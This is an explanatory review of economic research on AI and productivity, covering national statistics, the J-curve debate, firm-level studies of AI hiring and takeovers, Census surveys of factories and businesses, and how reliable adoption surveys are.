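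Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to show up in national growth faster than steam did because an industry's contribution depends on its share of the economy. An industry that makes up 0.5 percent of the economy and becomes 20 percent more productive in a year adds 0.1 percentage points to national growth. An industry that makes up 4 percent needs to improve by only 2.5 percent to add the same amount. Steam engines reached 4 percent of British GDP only in the 1860s, about a century after their introduction, whereas software production and delivery are already at about that level in some economies.

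By their figures, American labour productivity (output per hour) grew by 0.8 percent a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 2 percent a year from 2017 to 2024. Software and software research contributed half the growth in the later period and half the acceleration. They conclude that AI's effect is already visible in official statistics, and that in the long run AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to American productivity growth and about 0.3 points to European growth.

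These estimates don't rely on share prices, so a bubble can't inflate them in the same way. But the contribution since 2017 covers all software, including payroll systems and video games, so it is better read as an upper estimate of AI's contribution through software. The period starts in the year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and most of it was over before ChatGPT came out. The figure also leaves out the redesign and training that Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to include.

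Baily, Byrne and co-authors noted at the American Economic Association's session that the productivity trend already includes gains from earlier advances in information technology, such as machine learning. Generative AI can raise growth above that trend only if it contributes more than those advances did.

National statisticians record software as investment, but they miss much of what firms build around AI. Brookings' *Counting AI* lists proprietary datasets, prompt libraries, internal model tests and the routines staff need to use the models, most of which firms expense. Quality is also hard to measure. If a firm's fine-tuning doubles what a model can do but the recorded cost stays the same, official figures may show no increase in output or capital.

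Applying the old multiplier to AI spending would also be risky because the firms that build new processes around AI may not own the computers. In the 2002 study, the same firms usually did both. Today a few companies own most of the data centres, while an insurer might rent the models and redesign its own claims process, with recorded AI investment close to zero. A multiplier on data-centre spending would credit the insurer's hidden assets to the cloud company and could badly misestimate the total value of such assets.

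### Has the upturn begun?

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the past decade, according to The Decoder, which also noted that he had co-founded an AI consulting firm.

The Economist disagreed, in an article that appeared in Australia as The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. It estimated productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average. Brynjolfsson had pointed to strong output with few new workers, but that combination is common. Since 1950, output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of years.

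Newer figures haven't settled the question. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but by only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. Quarterly rates vary a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports an increase of 2.1 percent over the year to that quarter.

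If the J-curve's harvest phase has begun, official total factor productivity should rise along with output per hour, because unmeasured capital is helping to produce measured output. A rise in output per hour alone could simply mean that each worker has more recorded equipment.

Output per hour and total factor productivity have diverged so far. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy had entered a long period of high growth. At the end of 2025, that chance was 57 percent based on output per hour, but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity. Adjusted for how intensively firms use their staff and machines, total factor productivity grew just 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5 percent.

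That looks more like the investment phase than the later phase when returns appear, though the figures would look the same if AI had had very little effect. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more negative. In interviews for Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), he said that total factor productivity was falling, based on the weaker data from early 2026.

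The San Francisco Fed's economists are cautiously optimistic because the 1990s boom began with a similar divergence. When they ran their model on data only up to 1997, the estimated odds of a boom were rising but uncertain, even though the boom is obvious in hindsight.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, rejects the comparison with the late 1990s in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Output growth rose to about 5 percent a year in the late 1990s, but since 2022 output has grown at about its earlier pace while firms added far fewer hours of work. CSIS attributes this to labour hoarding, in which firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let the number shrink. Shedding the extra staff raises output per hour without any new technology, as it did after the 2009 recession, and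 the gain doesn't continue.

To test this, CSIS compared industries. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022 or where productivity accelerated. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept did predict the cutbacks. This is the strongest evidence so far against an AI boom, but the industry productivity figures end in 2024, before much of the recent growth in AI use. CSIS also found that recorded capital had grown more slowly than before, which it says is hard to reconcile with a technology boom unless the figures miss a great deal of intangible capital. The J-curve predicts that they do, so resolving this disagreement requires better measurement of intangible capital.

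*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed study by Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), did find faster productivity growth in industries that had adopted more AI. The difference from CSIS may come from measuring adoption rather than exposure, since an industry can have many tasks that suit AI but hardly use it. Even so, adoption explained little of the national increase, and a small group of industries accounted for most of the gains.

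Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, similarly conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had a small effect on national productivity, and that the recent increase mostly reflects causes older than generative AI. Bontadini and colleagues credit AI with the gains from software since 2017, whereas Carollo and colleagues focus on generative AI, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, sees some productivity gains but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He estimates that AI has so far affected the economy mainly through demand, with data-centre construction and the stock market boom together raising GDP by about 0.6 percent.

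The dispute has consequences for the federal budget. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office began assuming in its forecasts that AI will raise output per worker. CSIS calculates that the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the recent productivity acceleration due to falling hours reverses completely.

Furman's interview with Feng suggests why national productivity figures may stay unclear for some time. He divided firms into three groups. Some have assigned many people to find uses for AI but have gained little so far, which lowers their productivity. Most haven't used AI on a large scale. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. In the national average, the first group's losses can hide the last group's gains, even if both are large.

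## Company records: which firms gain from hiring AI workers

Researchers can use company records to compare individual firms, which they can't do with a national average. They build a panel (data on the same firms over several years) that links each firm's accounts to its employees' résumés, its job adverts or its patents. They can then check whether firms that hire more AI workers go on to sell more, employ more people or earn more.

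Babina, Fedyk and colleagues note in their slides *Measuring Firms' Technology Use with Employees' Job Data* (2021) that patents are a suitable measure for firms that produce innovations. An insurer that settles claims with machine learning may never patent anything, but its engineers' résumés can still show that it uses the technology.

A harder problem is that firms choose whether to hire AI workers. An insurer that expects to expand next year may hire engineers now, and it might have grown just as much without them. Comparing each firm with itself over time doesn't solve this, because a new chief executive may hire engineers and fix the sales department in the same year. Researchers therefore look for an instrument, something that changes how many AI workers a firm hires but doesn't otherwise affect its results.

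### Growth without higher productivity

*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) is the starting point for most of this work. The paper measures how much firms invested in AI using résumés and a list of 67 skills, including deep learning and natural language processing. Firms that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value, but their productivity didn't measurably improve. Most of the growth came from new products, and it was concentrated among larger firms.

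The growth results held up when the study used firms' access to graduates from universities strong in AI as an instrument. The method assumes that those universities don't help the same firms in other ways, for example by supplying better programmers or managers.

A company can grow without becoming more productive. Suppose the insurer uses its models to price a new policy for delivery drivers, and sales and staff both rise by 20 percent. Revenue per employee hasn't changed, but the shareholders own a bigger company. The J-curve is another possible explanation, as it was for Rock's similar result.

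Choo (2026), in *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*, points out that the growing firms in Babina and colleagues' results may also be taking customers from their competitors.

Patent data give a more favourable picture of productivity. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, studied 2,600 innovative American companies from 2011 to 2021. They estimate that AI raised total factor productivity by 8.87 percent at firms that adopted it and lowered it by 0.7 percent at firms that didn't, for an overall gain of 0.61 percent. The small loss at non-adopters is consistent with adopters taking some of their business. All the firms had patents, so the result may not apply to companies that only use AI.

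Morse and Nain (2026) also find faster growth in output, profits and employment at firms whose inventions build on AI. In their data, both new products and new processes contributed, which is evidence against treating AI as mainly a source of new products.

### Buying the missing data

These studies show that firms with more AI tend to grow, but testing for complements requires checking whether AI adds more at firms that also have another asset. *When AI Acquires Data* (Fang, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tests this using takeovers, where a firm with AI skills can buy the data it lacks.

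The researchers started with 4,464 takeovers of American companies between 2009 and 2019, and counted AI skills from LinkedIn profiles. To measure a target's data, they counted words about data security in the risk section of its annual report, reasoning that a firm with more data has more to protect. This measure is rough, since an insurer with three incompatible databases would still write at length about data security even though its records were unusable. But the researchers got similar results when they had a language model rate targets' data from their business descriptions.

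Firms with many AI skills seemed to look for data when they bought other companies. Fang and colleagues compared about 500 actual acquisitions with several thousand hypothetical ones between similar companies. For buyers with many AI skills, the estimated odds of having bought a given target were 1.5 to 1.7 times as high if the target was rich in data. For buyers with few AI skills, the odds were slightly lower if the target was rich in data.

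The next table shows the buyer's share returns and the two firms' patent applications after the announcement. The returns cover seven trading days and are relative to those in deals where the buyer had few AI skills and the target had little data. The patent figures, calculated from the study's estimates, compare applications over the next three years with those of similar pairs of firms whose deal fell through.

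| Buyer's AI skills | Target's data | Buyer's share return | Patent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Little | Baseline | 56% higher |
| Many | Little | 3.0 points higher | 28% higher |
| Few | Much | 2.0 points lower | 50% lower |
| Many | Much | 6.1 points higher | 65% higher |

Milgrom and Roberts's definition of complements applies directly to the returns. AI skills add 8.1 points when the target has a lot of data (from −2.0 to 6.1) and 3.0 points when it has little. The 5.1-point difference is the estimated value of combining AI skills with data.

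That estimate is uncertain because it rests on just 429 deals. Of the three differences in returns, only the 6.1-point difference can be distinguished from zero. The regression also controls for every combination of industry and year, and of state and year, which leaves few similar deals to compare.

The patent results are statistically stronger, but buyers with AI skills and data-rich targets did only a little better than pairs with neither. The more striking result is that patents halved when a firm with few AI skills bought a company with much data. This is still evidence that AI skills and data are complements, because data went with fewer inventions when the buyer had few AI skills and more when it had many. However, the comparison uses only 58 failed deals, split among four groups, and some may have failed because the buyer discovered that the target's technology was poor.

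When a firm with few AI skills bought one with many, the buyer's shares did 5.4 points worse than the baseline. Choo's review, drawing on older research about how companies learn, suggests the reason is that a firm that has done no exploratory work of its own may be unable to judge or use what it buys.

Fang and colleagues also used nearby AI graduates as an instrument for buyers' AI skills, and buyers with more AI skills still earned higher returns. This supports a general effect of AI skills, but it doesn't show that combining those skills with data caused the extra return.

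### When the complement lies outside the firm

Some complements are beyond any single firm's control. A drug company with excellent engineers can't do much if the biological databases it needs don't exist yet. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, call this condition "domain AI readiness", meaning the degree to which a technical field has already adopted AI.

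They measured a firm's readiness with Chinese patents, which carry codes for the fields they draw on. For each field and year, they counted how often its code appeared on the same patent as an AI code, ranked the fields, and gave each a score from 0 to 1. A firm's readiness is the average score of its patents. In their example, a company with one patent in a field that scores 0.8, six in a field that scores 0.5 and three in a field that scores 0.6 has a readiness of 0.56.

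The sample was more than 3,000 listed Chinese firms from 2016 to 2022. Zeng and colleagues combined three signs of a firm's AI capability: AI terms in management's report, the share of job adverts asking for AI skills, and AI-related assets. They then estimated how next year's revenue per employee varied with both capability and readiness. Leaving out the other terms, the result was

effect of one more unit of AI capability = −0.030 + 0.027 × readiness.

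These are approximately proportions, so at a readiness of 0, one more unit was associated with 3 percent less revenue per employee. The loss was 1.7 percent at the average readiness of 0.48 and 0.3 percent, or practically nothing, at the maximum of 1. These estimates don't support Zeng and colleagues' description of the overall effect in ready fields as positive, because a firm would need a readiness of 1.09 to break even and the scale stops at 1. For total factor productivity, the estimated effect was still −1.4 percent at full readiness.

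The study finds a complement in the sense that AI did better where the field was ready. But the result there was still a loss, though a smaller one, so a manager who read only the positive interaction would be misled.

Readiness can rise because a firm's field changes or because the firm moves into a different field. Zeng and colleagues separated the two and found a clear interaction with AI capability only for changes in the field. They advise firms in unready fields to wait instead of moving into new ones for the sake of AI. That advice was reasonable for 2016 to 2022, but it may be less useful now that an insurer can rent a language model that already reads accident reports.

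Their measure of AI capability is also very broad, and it includes some ordinary spending on computers. They search management's reports for terms such as mobile payment and digital marketing, and they count servers, software and websites as AI assets.

Because firms choose how much AI capability to build, Zeng and colleagues used the number of AI policies in each firm's province as an instrument. This made the estimates about 10 to 20 times larger, which they take as a sign that the true effects are larger. Read literally, the new estimates mean that one more unit of AI capability cuts revenue per employee by 69 percent in a field with no readiness, which is hard to believe. The policies predicted AI capability only weakly and may have come with other help for local firms, so the simpler estimates are the better guide.

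### The largest American companies in 2025

The data in all of these studies end before generative AI was widely used. But *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025. It uses a language model to score each company on the statements about AI in its annual report, from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI is central to the firm's strategy and built into its operations).

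In 2025, 11 percent of the companies scored 5, and another 10 percent scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. Two-thirds of the companies at the top level were in technology. Seventy percent of software and services firms had reached that level, but no bank or insurer had. About 61 percent of insurers were at level 3, with AI in particular products or processes but no emphasis yet on financial results.

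Outside technology, net profit margins (profit as a share of revenue) fell and then rose as firms adopted more AI. Compared with the same firm's margin at level 1, the margin was 2.7 percentage points lower at level 3 and 12.6 points higher at level 5. Technology firms' margins were about 5 points higher at level 5 than at level 1, with no clear dip in between.

Accounting rules may explain part of the dip, because a firm at level 3 has to expense most of what it spends on preparing for AI. But when Yu and colleagues compared firms only with others in the same sector and year, the dip was no longer statistically significant.

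The large gain at level 5 held up in that comparison, but it comes from just 19 companies outside technology, so individual firms can greatly affect the estimate. In the results for Tobin's q, leaving out two companies whose share prices had collapsed for other reasons cut the estimate for this group by almost half. Yu and colleagues claim only correlations, since profitable firms can better afford AI and may adopt it because they expect to do well.

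Among technology firms, those with deep adoption had more employees. Yu and colleagues think size probably led to adoption, because a large firm has more data, can spread the fixed cost of a system over more sales, and can survive a failed project. The same reasons could explain why Babina and colleagues found the gains concentrated in larger firms.

The study found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee. If margins rose at the top level while revenue per employee stayed the same, those firms must have spent less per dollar of sales. They may have paid suppliers or staff less, but annual reports alone don't show which.

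### What workers keep

The best evidence on pay comes from freelancers. In *What is the Price of a Skill?*, Stephany and Teutloff (2023) used records from an online platform to estimate what 962 skills were worth to workers in the United States. AI skills raised pay by 21 percent on average. A skill was worth more when it could be combined with many other skills, especially varied and valuable ones. Most skills also paid best alongside skills of a different type. By this logic, an insurance adjuster who learns machine learning may gain more than a programmer who already has similar skills.

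Workers therefore own some of the complements to AI skills. An adjuster who can also build models takes both abilities to the next employer, while the insurer keeps its clean records. The worker should get most of the value that comes from combining AI skills with knowledge of insurance, but shareholders should get a larger share of the value that comes from combining those skills with the records.

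Freelancers can easily compare offers because they sell to many clients. The 21 percent may not apply to an engineer who has spent six years on one insurer's systems and so has fewer offers to compare.

High pay doesn't prove that a firm is using a specialist well, either. Choo discusses research on American inventors that raises the possibility that established companies pay more without getting more inventions. The firm might lack the equipment or budget for the specialist's project, or it might want to keep the specialist away from a competitor. It might also be waiting for the right moment, which could be sensible.

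To see how the gain is divided between a firm and its workers, a researcher would need both pay and profits for the same firm, and none of the usual sources has both. LinkedIn profiles list skills and employers but not salaries. Company accounts report profits but not what the firm pays for each skill. The freelancing platform records what a client paid but not what the client earned from the work. The takeover study suggests that buyers with more AI skills kept a larger share of the gain, but it measures only the split between two groups of shareholders.

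Payroll records linked to company accounts would let a researcher follow engineers who leave a firm with good data for one without. If their pay stays the same but they add much less to profits at the new firm, the first firm's owners had been keeping the return on the data. Such links are rare, partly because payroll records are confidential.

### Firms founded around AI

Startups built around AI never had an old process to redesign. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared these startups with others of the same age and industry. Their main sample was companies backed by Y Combinator, an American startup investor, from 2020 to 2024. The AI firms were 25 percent smaller but had comparable valuations. The share of engineers on their staff was 13 percent higher, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent lower.

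HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* also reports results from a broader sample of venture-backed companies, in which AI firms had only 12 percent fewer employees but a 76 percent higher valuation per employee. The smaller staff alone would raise valuation per employee by about 14 percent, so most of the difference must come from higher valuations. Investors have been keen on AI startups, and some of those valuations may not last.

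Building AI into the product predicted a workforce smaller by roughly 10 employees. At FazeShift, for example, which automates the collection of unpaid invoices, ten people do work for which a conventional supplier would need many more. Staff working faster with AI tools doesn't seem to explain the small teams. AI startups named tools such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in their job adverts 2.6 times as often as other startups, but naming these tools didn't predict a smaller workforce.

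Kim and Koning compared startups with other startups, none of which had decades of old routines, so they didn't test whether an established firm's processes have become a burden. Their results are also correlations, and founders who choose AI may differ from those who don't.

A startup's freedom from old processes also has a drawback. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a study of how organisations use AI, observes that AI-native firms begin at the technical frontier, but argues that small firms suffer most from imitation because the applications they can afford are cheap and so easy to copy. Firms that build their own AI also face the risk that anyone may soon be able to buy the same thing.

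The insurer, by contrast, has a claims history that is hard to copy, and the takeover study gives some reason to think that such data make AI skills more valuable. But a startup would be unlikely to recreate the insurer's four desks. The insurer could find out how much the desks cost by giving a small team the claims records, letting it bypass the desks, and comparing the cost and accuracy of the two routes on similar claims.

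## Surveys of factories and businesses

Employee profiles and annual reports show which firms have AI, but little about how it changes the work. The US Census Bureau has asked factory managers about those changes in unusual detail. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) linked the managers' answers to official records of each factory's output. Factories that used more AI were less productive at first, and most of the loss occurred at older factories.

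### What the surveys asked

The main survey covered about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021. Answering was compulsory, and the response rate was 68 percent. The average plant had about 170 employees and was nearly 29 years old. A second survey asked firms about their technology in 2017. The researchers linked it to production records for 2012 and 2017 and to growth data up to 2021, for a sample of about 55,000 firms.

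The 2021 survey defined AI as a machine-based system that can learn about its environment and then make predictions, recommendations or decisions. One set of questions covered six activities, such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. Another set asked about specific technologies, such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. A manager who doesn't recognise a technology's name may still know that the plant's maintenance software uses AI. Only 22.8 percent of plants used any AI, although 91 percent stored at least some information digitally.

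McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index. They scored each use as yes or no, gave rarer uses more weight, and added up the scores. They then rescaled the total to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The survey also scored *structured management practices*, the routine use of targets, monitoring and incentives. Managers reported, for example, who reviews the plant's performance figures and how many workers know its production targets. Plants with more monitoring and targets used more AI, while those that tied pay and promotion closely to performance used slightly less. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) also report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict its AI use. They see a lack of organisational readiness as a key barrier.

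### A small loss and a very large one

In a simple comparison, plants one standard deviation higher on the index of AI use had about 10 percent more value added. Larger plants use more AI, though, and the advantage disappears when McElheran and colleagues compare plants of similar size in the same industry. When they also hold management, equipment and other technology fixed, total factor productivity is 1.33 percent lower for each standard deviation of AI use.

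Plants with the most to gain from AI probably adopt it first, which would hide part of any productivity loss. The researchers therefore used an instrument based on a question about what had prevented or delayed AI use. Cost was the most common answer, at 43 percent, and 12 percent of plants named a lack of AI expertise. The instrument indicates which plants did not name a lack of expertise. The method assumes that AI expertise affects productivity only through AI use. The researchers find this plausible because most plant managers had been in their jobs for over five years and few would have been hired for their knowledge of AI.

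Plants that didn't report a lack of expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their labour productivity was about 6 percent lower (0.064 in logarithms). The estimate assumes that the extra AI caused the whole productivity gap, so one more standard deviation of AI lowers log productivity by 0.064/0.083, or 0.77, which is a fall of 54 percent. A version that also holds equipment fixed gives a 44 percent fall in total factor productivity.

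The 44 percent estimate applies only to plants that would adopt AI if they had the expertise and otherwise wouldn't, about 3 percent of the sample. Plants that would hire the expertise themselves don't affect it, and neither do plants that wouldn't adopt AI in any case. The 3 percent were more likely than the average plant to belong to a multi-plant firm and to sell everything online, so they had reasons to want AI. But they were less prepared for it, like the insurer that hired engineers before it had cleaned its records. Their odds of being highly digitised were 60 percent lower than average, and their odds of sharing a site with headquarters were about half the average.

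The estimate is also fragile, because dividing by 0.083 multiplies any error by twelve. If it takes a capable manager to notice that a plant lacks AI expertise, plants reporting the problem would be better run, and the others would look less productive even if AI had done no harm. Controlling for management practices and staff education reduces this risk.

The researchers also checked single-plant firms and job shops, which make small custom batches. In both groups, plants with expertise used no more AI than others, so if AI causes the productivity gap, these groups should not have one. The researchers found no gap, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out one of 6 percent. When they instead used the survey answer that AI was already widely used at the plant as the instrument, they found no productivity loss.

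A third comparison follows the same firms from 2012 to 2017, assuming that practically none used AI in 2012. For each standard deviation of AI use, sales fell by 2.6 percent and total factor productivity by 1.9 percent relative to other firms. In all three comparisons, AI use lowered productivity at first. A loss of 1 to 2 percent is a better estimate for the typical AI-using manufacturer than 44 percent.

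McElheran and colleagues used a figure of 60 percent in an April 2025 draft, and MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* repeats it. The coefficient in the December version is −0.587, so the drafts may differ only in how they convert logarithms into percentages.

### Disruption first, growth later

The researchers also looked for direct signs of disruption. Many American factories practise lean production, which keeps stocks low so that faults show up quickly. In the instrumental estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised the yearly change in unfinished stock by about $2.9 million, compared with an average change of $0.4 million. The number of robots rose by about half, and employment fell by about 43 percent. These estimates again apply only to the unusual 3 percent of plants, so the direction of each effect matters more than its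 size. A plant with more half-made goods may be struggling to coordinate its machines, or keeping a reserve in case the new system fails. More robots suggest that the plant is also rebuilding its production line.

Firms that used AI by 2017 grew faster over the next four years. For each standard deviation of AI use, growth was higher by 0.8 percentage points for employment, 0.5 points for revenue and 0.3 points for labour productivity. Young firms gained most. McElheran and colleagues put the productivity gain for younger plants at roughly 2 percent, but their equation gives that value only for a newly founded firm. The value falls to 0.8 percent for a ten-year-old firm and 0.3 percent for a 25-year-old one.

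These comparisons include only firms that survived until 2021. If early losses drove some AI users out of business, the growth figures overstate the average return on adopting AI. Even among survivors, the average gain in labour productivity was smaller than the earlier loss in total factor productivity, so many may not have recovered by 2021. The data don't include the year each firm adopted AI, so the researchers couldn't tell when the losses turned into gains.

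### What older plants gave up

The early losses were also much larger at older firms and plants. For 2012 to 2017, the estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised productivity by about 3 percent at a five-year-old firm, left it unchanged at a 13-year-old firm and lowered it by about 4 percent at a 50-year-old firm. In the 2021 survey, the instrumental method finds no measurable loss at plants less than 25 years old, but a 68 percent loss in total factor productivity at older plants.

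AI use also lowered older plants' scores for structured management practices by 0.83 standard deviations relative to younger plants. The decline was in monitoring and targets. Fewer ordinary workers at older AI-using plants than at younger ones reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. Both practices seem to have become more common at the younger plants.

McElheran and colleagues use research on an American car factory to explain why such practices matter. Workers there wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to change how the factory made cars. One worker's observation then helped everyone who later did the same job. The habit of using the boards was organisational capital, even though the boards themselves cost almost nothing.

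In a hypothetical bottling plant, operators meet every morning to discuss the previous day's stoppages. The plant installs an AI system that predicts breakdowns from sensor readings, and the meetings stop because the system now monitors the machines. But the operators also used the meetings to mention that one supplier's caps jam in damp weather, which no sensor records. Without the meetings, the plant can lose more bottles than before, even though the system may predict breakdowns very well.

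The researchers estimated how much of the loss such changes explain by multiplying the 0.83 by the effect of management practices on productivity in earlier research, including a field experiment in Indian factories. This gives a 32 percent loss, about half of the 68 percent. In the April draft, the share was one-third, and the December estimates also give about a third when compared in logarithms. The share depends on the method because the losses compound. A plant that loses 32 percent of its productivity and then 53 percent of what remains has lost 68 percent in total.

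Both shares assume that these practices were worth as much at plants with AI as they were in the earlier research. If the AI system did some of what the practices had done, plants lost less by dropping them. Older plants also cut more jobs after adopting AI, so some practices may have disappeared because the people who kept them going had left. The survey can't show whether the job cuts or the loss of the practices came first.

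Plants with more monitoring and targets were more likely to use AI, as one would expect if these practices complement AI. But at older plants, using AI reduced those practices, so adopting a technology can damage an asset that helped a firm adopt it.

At least some of the lost management practices were probably still useful, unlike the factory buildings that electric motors made outdated. The plants may have let these practices lapse because the new system seemed to replace them. The bottling plant could have kept its morning meeting and added the system's predictions to the agenda.

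The losses also depended on what a plant made and how its firm meant to grow. Plants with continuous production, which make large volumes of a few products, had a smaller loss that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Predictions are easier there because one day's work closely resembles the next. Firms that emphasised new products and markets also lost less, but those that pursued growth through low costs did not.

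McElheran told MIT Sloan that firms that had already digitised their work "have a much easier ride" because they have past data to predict from. Consistent with this, few of the 3 percent of plants that accounted for the largest losses were highly digitised.

### Lost output or unrecorded investment?

As in the J-curve, productivity at AI-using plants may look low only because staff are building assets that nobody counts. But a plant can also lose output without building anything, or lose unrecorded assets as well. Here are invented figures for a plant that normally produces 100:

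| What happens after the plant adopts AI | Recorded output | Change in unrecorded assets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff spend time building a better process | 90 | +10 | 100 |
| The new system disrupts production | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| It disrupts production, and useful old practices lapse | 90 | −10 | 80 |

Recorded output is the same in all three cases, so productivity figures alone can't distinguish them. McElheran and colleagues argue that the losses they found come mainly from real disruption. The extra unfinished stock and the lost management practices support this, because neither would be likely if output had fallen only because staff were busy improving processes. The later growth suggests that some plants were also building useful assets.

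If older plants lose unrecorded assets, national productivity figures are harder to correct. Economists would have to add hidden investment to output and subtract the value of the practices that firms abandon, neither of which appears in the accounts.

### Gains at other plants in the same firm

AI use at one plant may help the firm's other plants. A plant's labour productivity was about 40 percent higher for each additional standard deviation of AI use at the firm's other plants, holding its own AI use fixed. McElheran and colleagues describe this as a benefit to plants without AI in firms that use it elsewhere. One possible explanation is shared knowledge. Once staff at one plant have worked out how to predict a fault, other plants can use the method without the same disruption.

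The 40 percent estimate warrants as much caution as the 44 percent loss. Its instrument is the number of the firm's other plants that did not report a lack of AI expertise. That number tends to be higher in firms with more plants, and those firms may be more productive for other reasons. A firm might also move its easiest orders to plants that AI hasn't disrupted, which would raise those plants' productivity without any transfer of knowledge.

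Even so, the result shows a risk in judging AI only by performance at the plant that adopts it. If a firm tries a system at one site and applies the lessons at five others, the first site bears most of the cost and the gains appear at the others. A manager who looks only at the first site's figures might cancel a project that is profitable for the firm as a whole.

### How many firms use AI now

The factory study covers industrial AI before ChatGPT, so it can't show what happens when office staff start using chatbots. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent data from a Census Bureau survey, which received about 117,000 responses from American businesses of all kinds between November 2025 and early 2026.

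About 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent used it. The overall rate was 19.8 percent by early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

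Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three business functions or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. The losses in the factory study may therefore be a poor guide to AI's effects at these firms. Using a chatbot to draft adverts doesn't disrupt a production line, but the firm also gains less than it might from redesigning one.

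The survey also asked about training, changes to workflows and new technology investments. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that made more of these operational investments reported better commercial performance but were also more likely to report that AI had reduced employment. Only 2 percent of firms reported such reductions. Two-thirds of AI-using firms said that AI only helped staff with tasks and did not replace any. *AI adoption rises in UK without widespread job losses* (Mitchell, 2026) reports from official data that British employers also seem more likely to retrain staff than to cut jobs.

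Reported AI use is much higher in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. AI was used by 69 percent of all the firms and 78 percent of the American ones. Yet about nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed estimated that AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent so far and expected it to add another 1.4 percent over the next three years.

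Executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over those three years. American employees, asked the same questions, expected an increase of 0.5 percent. Employees who don't expect job cuts may be more willing to help redesign their work, but executives' plans could make them less willing.

### How far to trust the answers

US figures for AI adoption at the end of 2025 differ by a factor of four. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the surveys and adds a third, which asked individuals about their own work.

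| Who answered | What counted as AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses in the Census survey | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Individuals | Generative AI for their own work | 41% of people |
| Senior executives | Any of several listed technologies, from text generation to robotics | 78% of firms |

The share of firms that use AI can differ greatly from the share of workers those firms employ. If nine firms with five employees each don't use AI and one firm with 455 employees does, 10 percent of firms use it, but that firm employs 91 percent of the workers. A survey that lists technologies may remind executives of uses they would otherwise forget, but managers may not know how their staff use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that employees used AI for work tasks at 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms reported using it in a business function.

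Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses about their use of AI "in producing goods or services", and some respondents may have left out chatbots used for emails. It then changed the question to cover any business function. If the survey shows more AI use after the change than before, part of the increase may come from the new wording.

Only about 10 percent of the businesses in the Census sample responded, and businesses with something to say about AI may have been more willing to respond. Yotzov and colleagues did not pay the executives they surveyed, and the US and British teams confirmed the executives' positions, which helps keep out the impostors common in paid online surveys. The researchers also found that executives' forecasts of sales and employment usually came close to the actual results.

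Businesses' forecasts of AI use have become more accurate. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed, found that in the third quarter of 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. By late 2025, their expectations were close to what happened.

Survey answers about AI's effects are less reliable than answers about its use. Yotzov and colleagues had respondents choose from broad categories, such as an increase of up to 5 percent, and counted "no impact" as exactly zero. If the 89 percent who reported no effect on productivity had each gained 0.5 percent without noticing, the true average would be about 0.7 percent, more than double the estimate. A loss of 1.33 percent, like the one in the factory study, could also go unnoticed.

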